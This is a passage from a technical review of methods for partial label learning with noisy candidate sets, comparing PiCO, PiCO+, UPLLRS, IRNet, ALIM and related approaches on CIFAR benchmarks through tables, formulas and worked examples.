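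In the main comparison, URRL beat PiCO by 92.69% to 82.31% on CIFAR-10 at *q* = 0.5 and the same noise rate, and by 62.97% to 55.81% on CIFAR-100 at *q* = 0.05. Shi and colleagues didn't test PiCO+, so their results don't show which design is better.

*Pseudo-labelling meets Label Smoothing for Noisy Partial Label Learning* (2024) may also report PiCO scores on CIFAR-100 that are too low when the candidate sets are large. At a nominal noise rate of 0.1, PiCO drops from 65.90% at *q* = 0.01 to 53.05% at *q* = 0.1, while on clean sets it drops only from 73.78% to 71.55%. Noise could explain the difference, but so could early stopping, because Wang and colleagues left out the contrastive loss for the first 100 epochs at *q* = 0.1, and a run that stops early might never benefit from it.

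### Contrastive training without hard labels

PiCO's weakness is that it relies entirely on predicted labels to decide whether two images belong together. *Towards Effective Visual Representations for Partial Label Learning* (2023) removed PiCO's contrastive component on the grounds that it introduces noise and requires extra computation. Its method, PaPi, keeps the prototypes but uses a linear classifier to guide them, whereas PiCO uses the prototypes to guide the classifier. PaPi outperformed other partial label methods on image classification, so contrastive comparison isn't essential for good representations.

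Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Imprecise Class Labels*, still compare pairs of images, but grade each pair instead of treating it as simply same-class or different-class. They estimate a probability distribution over classes for each image and use the dot product of two images' distributions to set how strongly the loss pulls their embeddings together. If the distributions are independent and accurate, the dot product is the probability that both images show the same class. The loss also pulls together two views of the same image, whatever the labels, and penalises large similarities across the dataset so that the embeddings don't all collapse to one point. Adding this method to existing ones improved accuracy by up to 6.8% when many single labels were wrong and up to 7.8% when candidate sets were large.

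Zhou and colleagues treat those two problems separately, and their candidate sets always contain the true label. When a set omits the true label, the estimate of the label distribution matters a great deal. For example, the noisy donkey photograph could be paired with a clean one whose candidates are donkey and horse, using the worked example's predictions for both. If each distribution stays within its candidate set, the similarity is only 0.05, because horse is the only class in both sets. With the noise-aware Bayes' rule above and η = 0.3, the similarity rises to 0.37. Soft pairs could therefore help with noisy sets, but only if the distributions give some probability to labels outside the candidate sets.

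Contrastive pairs can also be formed without labels, so that wrong labels cannot corrupt them. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) trains on single noisy labels and adds the original form of contrastive learning from MoCo, the method from which PiCO took its queue and key network. MoCo's loss pulls together two views of the same image and pushes all other images away, including those of the same class. The 2026 method also creates candidate sets itself, by replacing each label it identifies as probably wrong with a set of candidates.

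### Starting from a pretrained network

All these methods try to learn good embeddings from the same images whose labels are in doubt, but a pretrained network already has good embeddings. In *Tuning the Right Foundation Models is What you Need*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested one such network, CLIP, which was trained contrastively to match images with their captions. They used CLIP's embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a donkey" as the classifier's starting weights and adjusted only a small part of CLIP's weights, usually for ten epochs. The table compares their results with those of a large convolutional network trained from scratch. All the candidate sets contain the true label.

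| Method | CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 89.8 → 97.2 | 71.6 → 86.4 |
| CR-DPLL | 97.1 → 96.8 | 82.8 → 88.9 |
| LWS | 54.8 → 96.7 | 55.2 → 80.9 |
| Averaged MAE | 80.5 → 96.9 | 4.6 → 83.9 |
| Averaged GCE | 90.0 → 96.4 | 77.2 → 84.8 |

With CLIP, the five methods are within a point of each other on CIFAR-10, and most of them also stay accurate with larger candidate sets, except LWS, which gets 14.8% on CIFAR-100 at *q* = 0.2. CLIP makes the most striking difference for averaged MAE on CIFAR-100. It can classify 64.4% of CIFAR-100 images correctly without any training on them, so starting from CLIP probably avoids MAE's slow start. MAE is a bounded loss that had seemed unusable with 100 classes, but it may be a reasonable choice again.

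He and colleagues used CLIP's predictions to shorten the candidate sets, keeping only candidates in the half of the classes that CLIP rated most likely. This removed over 50% of the candidates without lowering accuracy, but they didn't test noisy sets. Training only a few weights for a short time should reduce memorisation, but the gradient still lowers the true class's score when that class is missing from the set. Noisy sets would therefore also need labels added, and CLIP's predictions are well suited to that because no candidate set has influenced them. The predictions would need checking, because more than a third of CLIP's first choices on CIFAR-100 are wrong.

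## Selecting examples whose candidate sets can be trusted

A training method can also try to find noisy candidate sets and stop training on them, instead of weakening their effect. For single noisy labels, researchers often use the small-loss rule, which treats the images with the lowest loss as correctly labelled. Networks fit correct labels first, so wrongly labelled images have noticeably high losses for a while. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* gives the example of Co-teaching, which trains two networks together, each learning from the low-loss images that the other picks.

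### How set size distorts the loss

The loss also depends on how many labels the candidate set contains. In the worked example, the network gives the donkey photograph probabilities of 0.60 for donkey, 0.20 for mule, and 0.10 each for horse and deer. The table shows the loss for this prediction with different candidate sets.

| Candidate set | True label included? | Average loss over the candidates | Lowest loss among the candidates |
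|---|---|---|---|
| donkey | yes | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| donkey, horse | yes | 1.41 | 0.51 |
| donkey, horse, deer | yes | 1.71 | 0.51 |
| mule | no | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| mule, horse | no | 1.96 | 1.61 |

The clean set with three labels has a higher average loss than the noisy set with one, so the small-loss rule would reject the clean set first. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for not selecting examples by loss in PiCO+.

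Suppose the network gives the true class probability *p* and every other class the same lower probability *r*. The average loss is then

$$-\log r \ \text{ for a noisy set}, \qquad -\log r - \frac{1}{|Y|}\log\frac{p}{r} \ \text{ for a clean set}$$

With ten classes, *p* = 0.55 and *r* = 0.05, every noisy set has a loss of 3.00. A clean set has a loss of 0.60 with one label, 1.80 with two and 2.60 with six. Noisy sets still have the highest loss, but the gap shrinks as clean sets get larger, so less variation between images can hide it.

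### Removing a few images at a time

Shi and colleagues nevertheless based UPLLRS on the average loss. Its first stage, recursive separation, works as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. Give a small network, a five-layer perceptron, random starting weights.
2. Train it for five epochs, with equal weights on the candidates.
3. Rank the images by loss and set aside the 3% with the highest loss.
4. Repeat with a new network and the remaining images.

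On CIFAR-100, each round lasts six epochs and removes 0.5% of the remaining images. The rounds continue until accuracy on a validation set stops improving or about 30% of the images are left, whichever comes first. Reaching 30% would take 39 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 240 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy should rise while most of the removed images are noisy, then fall as the procedure starts to remove clean ones.

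Shi and colleagues chose a simple network because complex ones overfit noisy sets faster. Restarting with random weights also erases anything the previous network had begun to memorise. The procedure trains for 100 epochs over 20 rounds, but no single network trains on an image more than five times. Each network also trains on a cleaner set than the one before, which should improve the ranking.

In the pilot experiment described earlier, which used *q* = 0.1, more than a quarter of the 4,000 highest-loss images were clean. This is a good reason not to remove all the high-loss images at once. When Shi and colleagues removed 3% per round, the proportion of clean examples among the remaining images rose steadily at all four nominal noise rates, from 0.1 to 0.4.

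The second stage trains a larger network on the remaining images with CR-DPLL, the consistency method described earlier, and reuses the set-aside images without their candidate sets. The table shows test accuracy (%) at *q* = 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and *q* = 0.05 on CIFAR-100, with nominal noise rates.

| Version of UPLLRS | CIFAR-10, η = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, η = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, η = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, η = 0.5 |
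|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.32 | 91.16 | 74.73 | 64.78 |
| Without the set-aside images | 93.07 | 89.81 | 74.35 | 64.56 |
| Without separation | 92.92 | 82.06 | 73.34 | 59.09 |

At η = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, separation alone adds 7.75 points, although it means training on fewer images. At η = 0.1 it adds only 0.15.

The benefit remains with larger candidate sets. At *q* = 0.5 and η = 0.5, UPLLRS reaches 89.56% on CIFAR-10, 11.25 points more than CR-DPLL. The flip procedure may leave only 25% of the sets noisy in that setting, but the ranking evidently still identifies many of them.

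### Keeping images close to a prototype

PiCO+ selects images by their similarity to the prototype of their most probable candidate, rather than by their loss. It keeps a fixed percentage of images, those with the highest similarity, and treats the rest as suspect. After a warm-up of 5 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 50 on CIFAR-100, it repeats the selection every epoch, so a rejected image can return. UPLLRS never restores the candidate set of an image it removes during the first stage.

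The number of candidates doesn't directly affect the similarity, but a larger noisy set is more likely to include a class that resembles the true one. With the similarities from the earlier example, the donkey photograph scores only 0.3 if its only candidate is deer, so it looks suspicious. If the candidates are mule and horse, it scores 0.6 and could be mistaken for an unusual mule.

Human annotators tend to make plausible mistakes, whereas the standard benchmarks add wrong labels at random. Wang and colleagues also tested a harder version of CIFAR-100, in which wrong candidates come only from the same group of five related classes. At η = 0.2, PiCO+ beat PiCO by 8.50 points there, compared with 13.17 on ordinary CIFAR-100 with *q* = 0.05. The smaller gain could be due to weaker selection or to other parts of PiCO+, such as the guessed labels, which are harder to get right when classes look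 alike.

To compare the two ways of selecting images, Wang and colleagues replaced the distance rule in PiCO+ with a ranking by cross-entropy loss. At η = 0.2, accuracy fell from 92.59% to 91.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.98% to 72.54% on CIFAR-100. They conclude that the loss is less informative for candidate sets, but the differences are small given that the CIFAR-10 sets contained about half of all the classes. If they calculated the loss from PiCO's pseudo-target, set size would have mattered less as training went on, because the pseudo-target concentrates on a single candidate and the loss then depends mostly on that candidate's probability.

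### When to select

Both rules depend on the early period in which the network has learned from clean sets but not yet memorised noisy ones. UPLLRS stays within this period by discarding each network after a few epochs. PiCO+ trains one network for 800 epochs, long enough to memorise noisy sets, but its main classification and contrastive losses use only selected images' candidate sets. If an image with a noisy set isn't selected, these losses can't train the network on that image's wrong candidates.

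Selecting too early also fails, because an untrained network can't tell a missing label from a class it hasn't learned. In *Partial-label Learning with Mixed Closed-set and Open-set Out-of-candidate Examples*, He, Feng and Yang (2023) removed the usual 30 epochs of warm-up from a selection method. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with added house-number photographs fell from 91.52% to 72.36%, about the same as with no disambiguation.

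### Reusing the rejected images

UPLLRS discards the labels of rejected images but still uses the images for semi-supervised learning. The network classifies a weakly altered copy of each image. If the network's highest class probability is at least 0.95, the predicted class becomes the target for a strongly altered copy. The prediction can be any class, even one outside the candidate set, so the donkey photograph could now get the label "donkey".

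In the ablation above, reuse added 1.35 points on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.5 but only 0.22 on CIFAR-100. At η = 0.3 on CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 70.38% to 70.31%. Shi and colleagues think predicted labels are less accurate with 100 classes. They also give the reuse loss a weight of 0.3 on CIFAR-100 instead of 2, which would limit its effect in either direction.

PiCO+ gains more from its rejected images, with increases of 2.26 points on CIFAR-100 at η = 0.2 and the five points on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier. It has more clean images to recover because, at that noise rate, it rejects twice as many images as there are noisy ones. The comparison also includes the effect of using rejected images in mixup, since the version without them leaves them out of the blended images too.

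Rejected images can also receive new candidate sets. Jo-SNC, the single-label method in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, gives a suspect image the five or ten labels to which a slowly updated copy of the network assigns the highest probabilities. The image's training target puts extra weight on these candidates but leaves some on the other classes, so a true label outside the new set still gets a small weight, whereas ordinary partial label training would give it none.

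### How selection errors reinforce themselves

If PiCO+ accepts a noisy donkey photograph as a mule, training moves the photograph's embedding towards the mule prototype and the prototype slightly towards the embedding. The two become more similar, so PiCO+ is more likely to accept the photograph again in the next epoch. Wrong guesses about rejected images add to the problem, as described earlier.

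The effect is large when the selected group's loss is weighted below the usual α = 2. On CIFAR-10 at *q* = 0.5 and η = 0.2, lowering α to 0.5 reduced accuracy from 92.59% to 76.16%, and lowering it to 0.1 reduced it to 67.41%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and wrong selection. On CIFAR-100, however, lowering α to 0.1 raised accuracy from 72.98% to 75.46%. Predictions for rejected images may be more reliable there, because at *q* = 0.05 each wrong label is rare and the true label stands out. Evidently, a weight that improves accuracy on one dataset can reduce it on another, even at the same noise rate.

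UPLLRS avoids part of this feedback by starting each round with a new network, so an image accepted by mistake is reassessed every five epochs. But after separation ends, the final network trains for up to 500 epochs and can still memorise any noisy sets that remain. The first stage also permanently loses clean images, likely including unusual photographs and images with many candidates, because both tend to have high losses.

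Checking an image's neighbours can prevent some selection errors. Jo-SNC accepts an image if the network's prediction agrees well enough with the image's label, or if its ten nearest neighbours all have that label and their predictions agree well with it on average. The second test can accept a clean image that is hard for the network to classify. This test would need adapting for candidate sets, because two sets can share several labels or differ in size. PALS, a method for noisy candidate sets, also uses neighbours to select images.

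### What the rules need to know in advance

Researchers set the selection rules using information that real annotations don't supply, such as the noise rate η. PiCO+ keeps 80% of the images at η = 0.1, 60% at 0.2, 50% at 0.4 and 40% at 0.5. Someone who assumed a noise rate of 0.1 when half the candidate sets were noisy would keep 80% of the images. Even with a perfect ranking, 30 of every 80 selected images would have noisy sets.

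UPLLRS doesn't need the noise rate, but it needs correctly labelled validation images to decide when to stop. Shi and colleagues split each dataset 4:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, which gives 40,000 training images and 10,000 validation images. On CIFAR-100, that is 100 correctly labelled validation images per class, enough to be useful for training. A smaller validation set would make the stopping point less certain. Even with 10,000 images, the standard error of the measured accuracy can be as high as 0.5 percentage points, and removing 3% of the training set may change accuracy by less than that.

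Jo-SNC avoids both requirements by setting its thresholds from the training data. It scores how well each prediction agrees with the image's label, from 0 to 1, and uses a running average of each class's scores as the threshold for that class. The thresholds therefore adapt to classes that are harder to learn, whereas PiCO+ applies one similarity threshold to every class. A version for candidate sets could group images by their most probable candidate, but an image whose true label is missing from its candidate set would always be in the wrong group.

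*Partial-Label Learning with Conformal Candidate Cleaning* (2025) tries to do without validation labels. It uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels calibrated to contain the true one with a chosen probability, and removes candidates outside this set. Calibration normally requires correct labels, so the method substitutes the classifier's own predictions. UPLLRS could use predicted labels in the same way, but its validation score would then measure agreement with an earlier classifier, including its mistakes. The pruning also assumes that the true label is among the candidates, and it can't restore a true label that is missing. However, a candidate set that shares no label with the conformal set would be a clear reason to suspect that the true label is missing.

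Another approach is to trust candidate sets that contain only one label. *Exploiting the Potential Supervision Information of Clean Samples in Partial Label Learning* (2025) treats these examples as correctly labelled and uses them to choose labels for their nearest neighbours. In classical partial label learning, a lone candidate must be the true label, but in noisy sets it may be wrong, and this method can then spread the error. On CIFAR-10 at *q* = 0.1, about 19,400 images have a single candidate, and under the swap procedure with η = 0.3, about 5,800 of those candidates are wrong. The risk could be greater with human annotators, who often give only one label.

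### Images from classes outside the list

The methods so far assume that every image belongs to one of the listed classes. A wolf in a collection of dog breeds has no correct label, so if a method rejects the image and then guesses a label for it, the guess will be wrong too. Wang and colleagues point out that distance to a prototype may also fail to identify such images, because the semi-supervised losses in PiCO+ push all images towards the prototypes.

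Wang and colleagues therefore add an energy score, calculated from the class scores before the softmax:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}$$

Low scores for every class give a high energy, which suggests that the image belongs to none of the classes. The softmax loses this information because it depends only on the differences between scores. For example, the scores (5, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −3, −3, −3) give identical probabilities, but their energies are −5.05 and −1.05.

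PiCO+ fits two bell curves to the energies and rejects images that probably belong to the higher one, so it doesn't need a labelled validation set to choose a threshold. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding 10,000 house-number photographs from SVHN to CIFAR-10 at *q* = 0.5 and η = 0.2. PiCO+ with energy-based rejection was 35.73 points more accurate than PRODEN. Much of that advantage comes from the rest of PiCO+, which they found was robust even without the energy score.

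He and colleagues handle both kinds of noisy image with one method. They call an image closed-set if its true class is on the list but missing from its candidate set, and open-set if its true class isn't on the list. To avoid the problem with set size, they use only the lowest loss among the candidates. The last column of the first table shows this loss, which is 0.51 for every clean set and 1.61 for every noisy one.

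They also calculate the minimum loss among the labels outside the set and compare the two minimums. The difference between them is the logarithm of the probability ratio that Xu and colleagues use, and the margin rule in IRNet compares the same two probabilities. The set is probably clean if the best candidate has the lower loss, and the image is probably closed-set noisy if a label outside the set does. He and colleagues average the network's outputs over several epochs to make these comparisons more stable.

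Open-set images should have a high loss on both the candidate labels and the labels outside the set, so the method selects images for which the sum of the two minimum losses is high. As described, this criterion doesn't separate them from images that the network classifies confidently. An image with a probability of 0.1 for each of ten classes has a sum of 2.30 + 2.30 ≈ 4.61. An image with a probability of 0.97 for the best candidate and 0.01 for the best outside label has a sum of 0.03 + 4.61 = 4.64. Yet the reported precision for open-set images is about 96% in one setting, so the code may assign the other two groups first.

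For closed-set noisy images, He and colleagues apply PRODEN's update to the labels outside the candidate set, a step they call reversed disambiguation. The donkey photograph with the candidates mule and horse would get targets of 0.86 for donkey and 0.14 for deer. This step uses the information that the listed labels are wrong, which UPLLRS and PiCO+ discard by treating rejected images as unlabelled. But if an image judged noisy was actually clean, its true label gets a target of zero.

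Open-set images get random candidate sets that keep changing. This is meant to use up network capacity that would otherwise go towards memorising wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN at *q* = 0.1, replacing the random sets with ordinary disambiguation lowered accuracy by only about one point. Replacing reversed disambiguation with the ordinary kind lowered it by 8 points with 20% closed-set noise and 14 points with 30%, so most of the gain comes from correcting closed-set images. Selecting examples by average instead of minimum loss lowered accuracy by less than two points, although the candidate sets are small at *q* = 0.1.

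The table shows test accuracy when 30% of the CIFAR-10 images are closed-set noisy and there are 30,000 additional open-set images.

| Source of open-set images | Method | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CR-DPLL | 81.26 | 76.84 | 63.28 |
| SVHN | He and colleagues | 90.20 | 83.28 | 64.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | CR-DPLL | 79.32 | 75.24 | 60.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | He and colleagues | 87.90 | 79.75 | 60.88 |

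The advantage shrinks from about nine points at *q* = 0.1 to less than one at *q* = 0.5, as the method gets much worse at identifying closed-set images. Accuracy is also lower when the open-set images come from CIFAR-100, whose images look more like CIFAR-10 images than house numbers do. These results depend on knowing even more than PiCO+ requires, because He and colleagues set the selection proportions to the true proportions of closed-set and open-set images. Setting them too low or too high reduced performance.

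Jo-SNC identifies open-set images without knowing their proportion. It compares the network's predictions for two altered copies of each suspect image and treats strong disagreement as a sign of an unknown class. For these images, it trains the network only to lower the probability of the least likely class, which is almost certainly wrong. In a test with 80 CIFAR-100 classes on the list and 20 unknown ones, Jo-SNC reached 67.81% accuracy when 20% of the labels in the known classes were corrupted, against 67.00% for the best earlier method. With 80% corrupted, it reached 41.10%, against 39.34%.

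## Repairing candidate sets during training

Most selection methods ignore a candidate set once they flag it as unreliable. Repair methods keep using the set but allow a label outside it to become the training target. The true class of a noisy example can then gain weight, provided that the network can identify the correct outside label.

### Adding the missing label

IRNet, the method that Lian and colleagues designed after their pilot experiment, adds a label to a candidate set when the network clearly prefers it to every candidate. Training starts with an ordinary partial label method, which in their experiments is PiCO. After this warm-up, IRNet checks every image in each batch, using the margin *m* between the best candidate and the best outside label. It corrects the set if three conditions hold for a small positive threshold *t*:

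1. The margin on the original image is at most −*t*.
2. The margin on every altered copy of the image is also at most −*t*.
3. The most probable outside label is the same for the original and every copy.

IRNet then adds that outside label and keeps the existing candidates. For the donkey photograph with the candidates mule and horse, the margin is −0.40 and donkey is the leading outside label, so the set becomes donkey, mule and horse. PRODEN's target for donkey rises from zero to 0.60/0.90 ≈ 0.67. Training previously pushed the donkey score down with a strength of 0.60 and now pushes it up with a strength of 0.07.

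A mistaken correction does limited harm because it only enlarges the set, so a clean set still contains the true label. Lian and colleagues also tried removing the least probable candidate at each correction to keep the set the same size. At η = 0.3, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.6 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-100. They attribute the drop to wrong predictions, which can make the swap remove the true label from a clean set.

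The check on altered copies matters most when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100 at *q* = 0.05 and η = 0.3, checking one weakly altered copy raised accuracy from 62.88% to 68.09%. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by about 1.5 points at the two lower partial rates and lowered it by 0.3 points at *q* = 0.5. Using two strongly altered copies lowered the CIFAR-100 result to 58.94%. Strong alterations can destroy details that the network needs, and a very strict check leaves many noisy sets uncorrected. The threshold *t* involves the same trade-off, and Lian and colleagues chose it by hand from values between 0.0001 and 0.016.

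### When to start correcting

An untrained network would add labels almost at random, while a network that has memorised the noisy sets no longer prefers the missing labels. The pilot experiment located the best point in between by using the true labels of the training images. Real annotations don't supply those, so IRNet uses validation accuracy instead. Writing $v_i$ for the validation accuracy after epoch *i*, warm-up ends at the first epoch *e* ≥ 10 for which

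$$\sum_{i=e-9}^{e} (v_i - v_{i-1}) < 10^{-5}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving $v_e - v_{e-10}$. Correction therefore starts as soon as validation accuracy is essentially no higher than it was ten epochs earlier. This happened at epoch 154 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 140 on CIFAR-100. Lian and colleagues also tried fixed starting points from epoch 1 to epoch 500. Accuracy rose and then fell as the start got later, and the automatic choice was competitive with the best fixed one. Because the rule compares only two epochs, a single chance dip in accuracy could trigger it early.

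Correction almost removes the best-last gap. The table gives accuracy in per cent at η = 0.3.

| Dataset and partial rate | Gap for PiCO alone | IRNet, best → last | Gap for IRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.1 | 7.02 | 92.38 → 92.22 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.3 | 7.49 | 91.35 → 91.14 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.5 | 2.11 | 86.19 → 85.89 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.01 | 4.42 | 68.77 → 68.49 | 0.28 |
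| CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.05 | 5.37 | 68.09 → 67.75 | 0.34 |
| MNIST, *q* = 0.5 | 17.29 | 99.12 → 98.97 | 0.15 |

The proportion of noisy sets also falls during training, quickly at first and then more slowly. Training IRNet to the end therefore gives nearly the same accuracy as stopping at the best epoch, but choosing when to start repairing the sets still requires correctly labelled validation images.

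### What IRNet's theorem assumes

Lian and colleagues prove that repeated correction can remove nearly all the noise. The proof depends on how clear each image is. Let *p*(*j* | *x*) be the true probability of class *j* for image *x*, and let the clarity *u*(*x*) be the highest of these probabilities minus the second highest. There are two assumptions:

- The network's error on an image is limited by the noise among clearer images. For constants α and ε, $|f_j(x) - p(j \mid x)| < \alpha N(x) + \varepsilon/6$, where *N*(*x*) is the proportion of noisy sets among images at least as clear as *x*.
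- No level of clarity is too rare or too common. The density of *u* stays between two positive constants $c_*$ and $c^*$, whose ratio $c^*/c_*$ is *l*.

The theorem also needs a good starting point. Above some clarity $m_0$, every image must have its most likely class in its candidate set, and the network must predict that class. This $m_0$ has to be less than 1 and greater than both ε and 2αη + ε/3. Each round then swaps labels in the images where the network strongly prefers an outside label, and trains a new network on the result. If the number of rounds *R* satisfies

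$$R > \frac{6 l \alpha}{\varepsilon} \log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-m_0}$$

then the proportion of noisy sets falls below $c^*\varepsilon$, and the network disagrees with the best possible classifier on less than the same proportion of images.

The proof starts with the clearest images and works downwards. For an image with clarity just below $m_0$, few of the clearer images have noisy sets, so the first assumption keeps the network's error on that image small. The network's top label is then correct, and adding it to the candidate set repairs the set. The next round can start from a slightly lower clarity.

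Progress is slow, since the formula requires about 132 rounds when α = 1, *l* = 2, ε = 0.1 and $m_0$ = 0.7, and each round trains a new network. IRNet instead trains one network, corrects sets batch by batch, and adds labels without the swap that the proof uses.

The starting condition also fails on the benchmarks, where the noise is random and affects 30% of the clearest images too. An extra round of correction could fix this, because the first assumption already implies that the network is right about every image with a clarity above 2αη + ε/3. The theorem therefore depends almost entirely on the first assumption, which memorisation violates. A network that has memorised "mule" for a donkey photograph makes a large error on that photograph, however clean the other candidate sets are. The theorem supports correcting sets before memorisation begins, but it doesn't provide a way to determine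 when that is.

### Weighting outside labels

Xu and colleagues leave the candidate set unchanged in ALIM and give outside labels a reduced weight in the pseudo-target:

$$s_j = \frac{f_j(x)}{P + \lambda(1-P)} \ \text{ for } j \in Y, \qquad s_j = \frac{\lambda f_j(x)}{P + \lambda(1-P)} \ \text{ for } j \notin Y$$

As before, *P* is the total probability of the candidates. At λ = 0 the target is the same as PRODEN's, and at λ = 1 it is the network's prediction.

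In the worked example, the network predicts probabilities of 0.60 for donkey, 0.20 for mule, 0.10 for horse and 0.10 for deer, and the candidate labels are mule and horse. Donkey gets a larger target than mule when 0.60λ > 0.20, or λ > 1/3. At λ = 0.5, the targets are 0.46 for donkey, 0.31 for mule, 0.15 for horse and 0.08 for deer.

Donkey now has the largest target, but 0.46 is still below the network's prediction of 0.60, so training continues to lower the donkey score, with a strength of 0.14 instead of 0.60. When λ is below 1, training lowers the score of any label outside the candidate set, because the formula always sets that label's target below the network's prediction.

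Two versions of ALIM avoid this. ALIM-Onehot puts all the weight on the leading label, so donkey gets a target of 1 and its score rises. ALIM-Scale raises every weight to the power 1/*K* before rescaling. *K* = 1 gives the formula above, and a smaller *K* sharpens the target. At *K* = 0.5, for example, donkey's target becomes 0.63, just enough to raise its score.

Xu and colleagues also derive λ from the expectation-maximisation argument that Wang and colleagues used for PiCO. In their version, λ is the probability that an outside label would produce this candidate set, divided by the same probability for a candidate. For the swap procedure, the noise-aware Bayes' rule given earlier makes the ratio

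$$\lambda = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta} \cdot \frac{|Y|}{C - |Y|}$$

At η = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, the ratio of an outside label's chance of being correct to a candidate's is 0.11 for a set of two labels and 0.64 for a set of six. The ratio is higher for longer sets because fewer outside labels share the 30% chance that the set is noisy, while more candidates share the other 70%. Despite these differences, ALIM uses one λ for all images, which Xu and colleagues describe as a simplification to revisit.

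### Choosing λ by counting images

Xu and colleagues set λ to the η-quantile of the probability ratio described earlier, between the best candidate and the best outside label, instead of calculating it from the noise procedure. The outside label gets the largest weight in the target exactly when an image's ratio is below λ. A fraction η of the images fall below λ, so ALIM redirects about as many images as there are noisy sets.

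The number of images selected is correct by construction, but some may be the wrong ones. Peng measured how accurately ALIM-Onehot separates clean examples from noisy ones on CIFAR-10 at *q* = 0.5. At η = 0.3, its accuracy was 97.31% for clean examples and 93.36% for noisy ones. At η = 0.4, the figures fell to 86.80% and 79.33%.

ALIM recalculates the quantile after every epoch, so λ rises if memorisation pushes the ratios up. The published algorithm doesn't cap λ at 1. If the network came to rank a candidate first in more than a fraction 1 − η of the images, λ would exceed 1 and ALIM would weight outside labels more heavily than candidates.

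Xu and colleagues suggest estimating the noise rate from a random subset labeled by experts or from the training data. Users can instead tune λ by hand, which gave similar accuracy in the paper's tests.

ALIM works with any method that uses a pseudo-target. The table shows accuracy before and after Xu and colleagues added ALIM to three methods at η = 0.3, without mixup. RC is the same algorithm as PRODEN.

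| Method | CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.01 | CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC | 75.24 → 85.53 | 49.74 → 56.75 | 45.77 → 55.67 | 40.31 → 46.87 |
| PiCO | 84.96 → 93.77 | 68.75 → 89.80 | 58.97 → 71.04 | 58.18 → 70.05 |
| CR-DPLL | 86.19 → 93.36 | 73.78 → 84.24 | 62.94 → 66.90 | 61.03 → 64.69 |

PiCO gains most in three of the four settings. Xu and colleagues suggest that its classifier and its prototypes correct each other's mistakes, much as two jointly trained networks can, but they didn't test this. RC may gain little at *q* = 0.5 simply because a network that is right only half the time can't reliably identify missing labels.

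### Do correction errors accumulate?

Xu and colleagues argue that a build-up of detection errors harms methods like IRNet. IRNet never removes a label it has added, so a mistake at epoch 160 still affects the target at epoch 900. ALIM starts from the original set each time it calculates a target, so it may recover from mistakes once the network improves.

The fairest test compares the two methods on top of PiCO without mixup, since mixup raises accuracy by itself.

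| Setting | IRNet | ALIM-Scale | ALIM-Onehot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.5, η = 0.1 | 91.51 | 92.52 | 92.67 |
| CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.5, η = 0.3 | 86.19 | 86.51 | 89.80 |
| CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.05, η = 0.1 | 70.73 | 73.77 | 72.28 |
| CIFAR-100, *q* = 0.05, η = 0.3 | 68.09 | 71.68 | 70.05 |

Both versions of ALIM beat IRNet here and in the other 14 settings that Xu and colleagues tested, but the results only weakly support their explanation. More noise should mean more errors to accumulate, so ALIM's lead should grow with η. ALIM-Onehot's lead on CIFAR-10 does grow, from 1.2 points to 3.6. But ALIM-Scale's lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 1.0 to 0.3, and most of its lead on CIFAR-100 is already present at η = 0.1.

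IRNet's last accuracy is very close to its best, which is also evidence against the idea that its errors do growing damage, although early mistakes could still lower its accuracy throughout training. The form of the target seems to matter at least as much. ALIM-Onehot does better on CIFAR-10, where the network's first choice is usually right, and ALIM-Scale does better on CIFAR-100, where committing to one of 100 classes is riskier. Resetting IRNet's candidate sets to the originals at every epoch would directly test whether accumulated errors reduce accuracy, but neither paper reports that experiment.

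### Separating examples and rebuilding their sets

Peng combines selection with repair. The method is designed to reduce the number of noisy sets and to shorten sets, because both changes tighten the error bound described earlier. IRNet's corrections, by contrast, make sets longer.

After a warm-up, the method finds each image's five nearest neighbours and averages the network's predictions for them, giving more similar neighbours more weight. Call the result *b*. The neighbours come from the features of BLIP-2, a pretrained model of images and text, so the noisy sets can't distort who counts as a neighbour. The method then measures the disagreement between *b* and PRODEN's target *s*, which stays inside the candidate set:

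$$E(x) = -\sum_{j \in Y} s_j \log b_j$$

Suppose the donkey photograph's neighbours give donkey 0.70, mule 0.15, horse 0.10 and deer 0.05. With the candidates mule and horse, *E* is 2.03. A clean photograph with the same predictions and the candidates donkey and horse has an *E* of 0.63.

Images with low *E* count as clean and those with high *E* as noisy, while the rest remain uncertain. At first every image is uncertain. The two thresholds then move towards each other until they meet at 60% of the way through training. If *t* rises from 0 to 1 over this period, the lower and upper thresholds are the percentiles

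$$r_l = \frac{t}{1+\kappa}, \qquad r_u = 1 - \frac{\kappa t}{1+\kappa}$$

The published formula has a maximum where it needs a minimum, which would make the thresholds meet immediately. The setting κ fixes the final proportion of images that the method treats as noisy at κ/(1 + κ). This is 29% at κ = 0.4, the best value in Peng's tests at η = 0.3. Tuning κ therefore amounts to estimating the noise rate, even though the method doesn't take that rate as an input.

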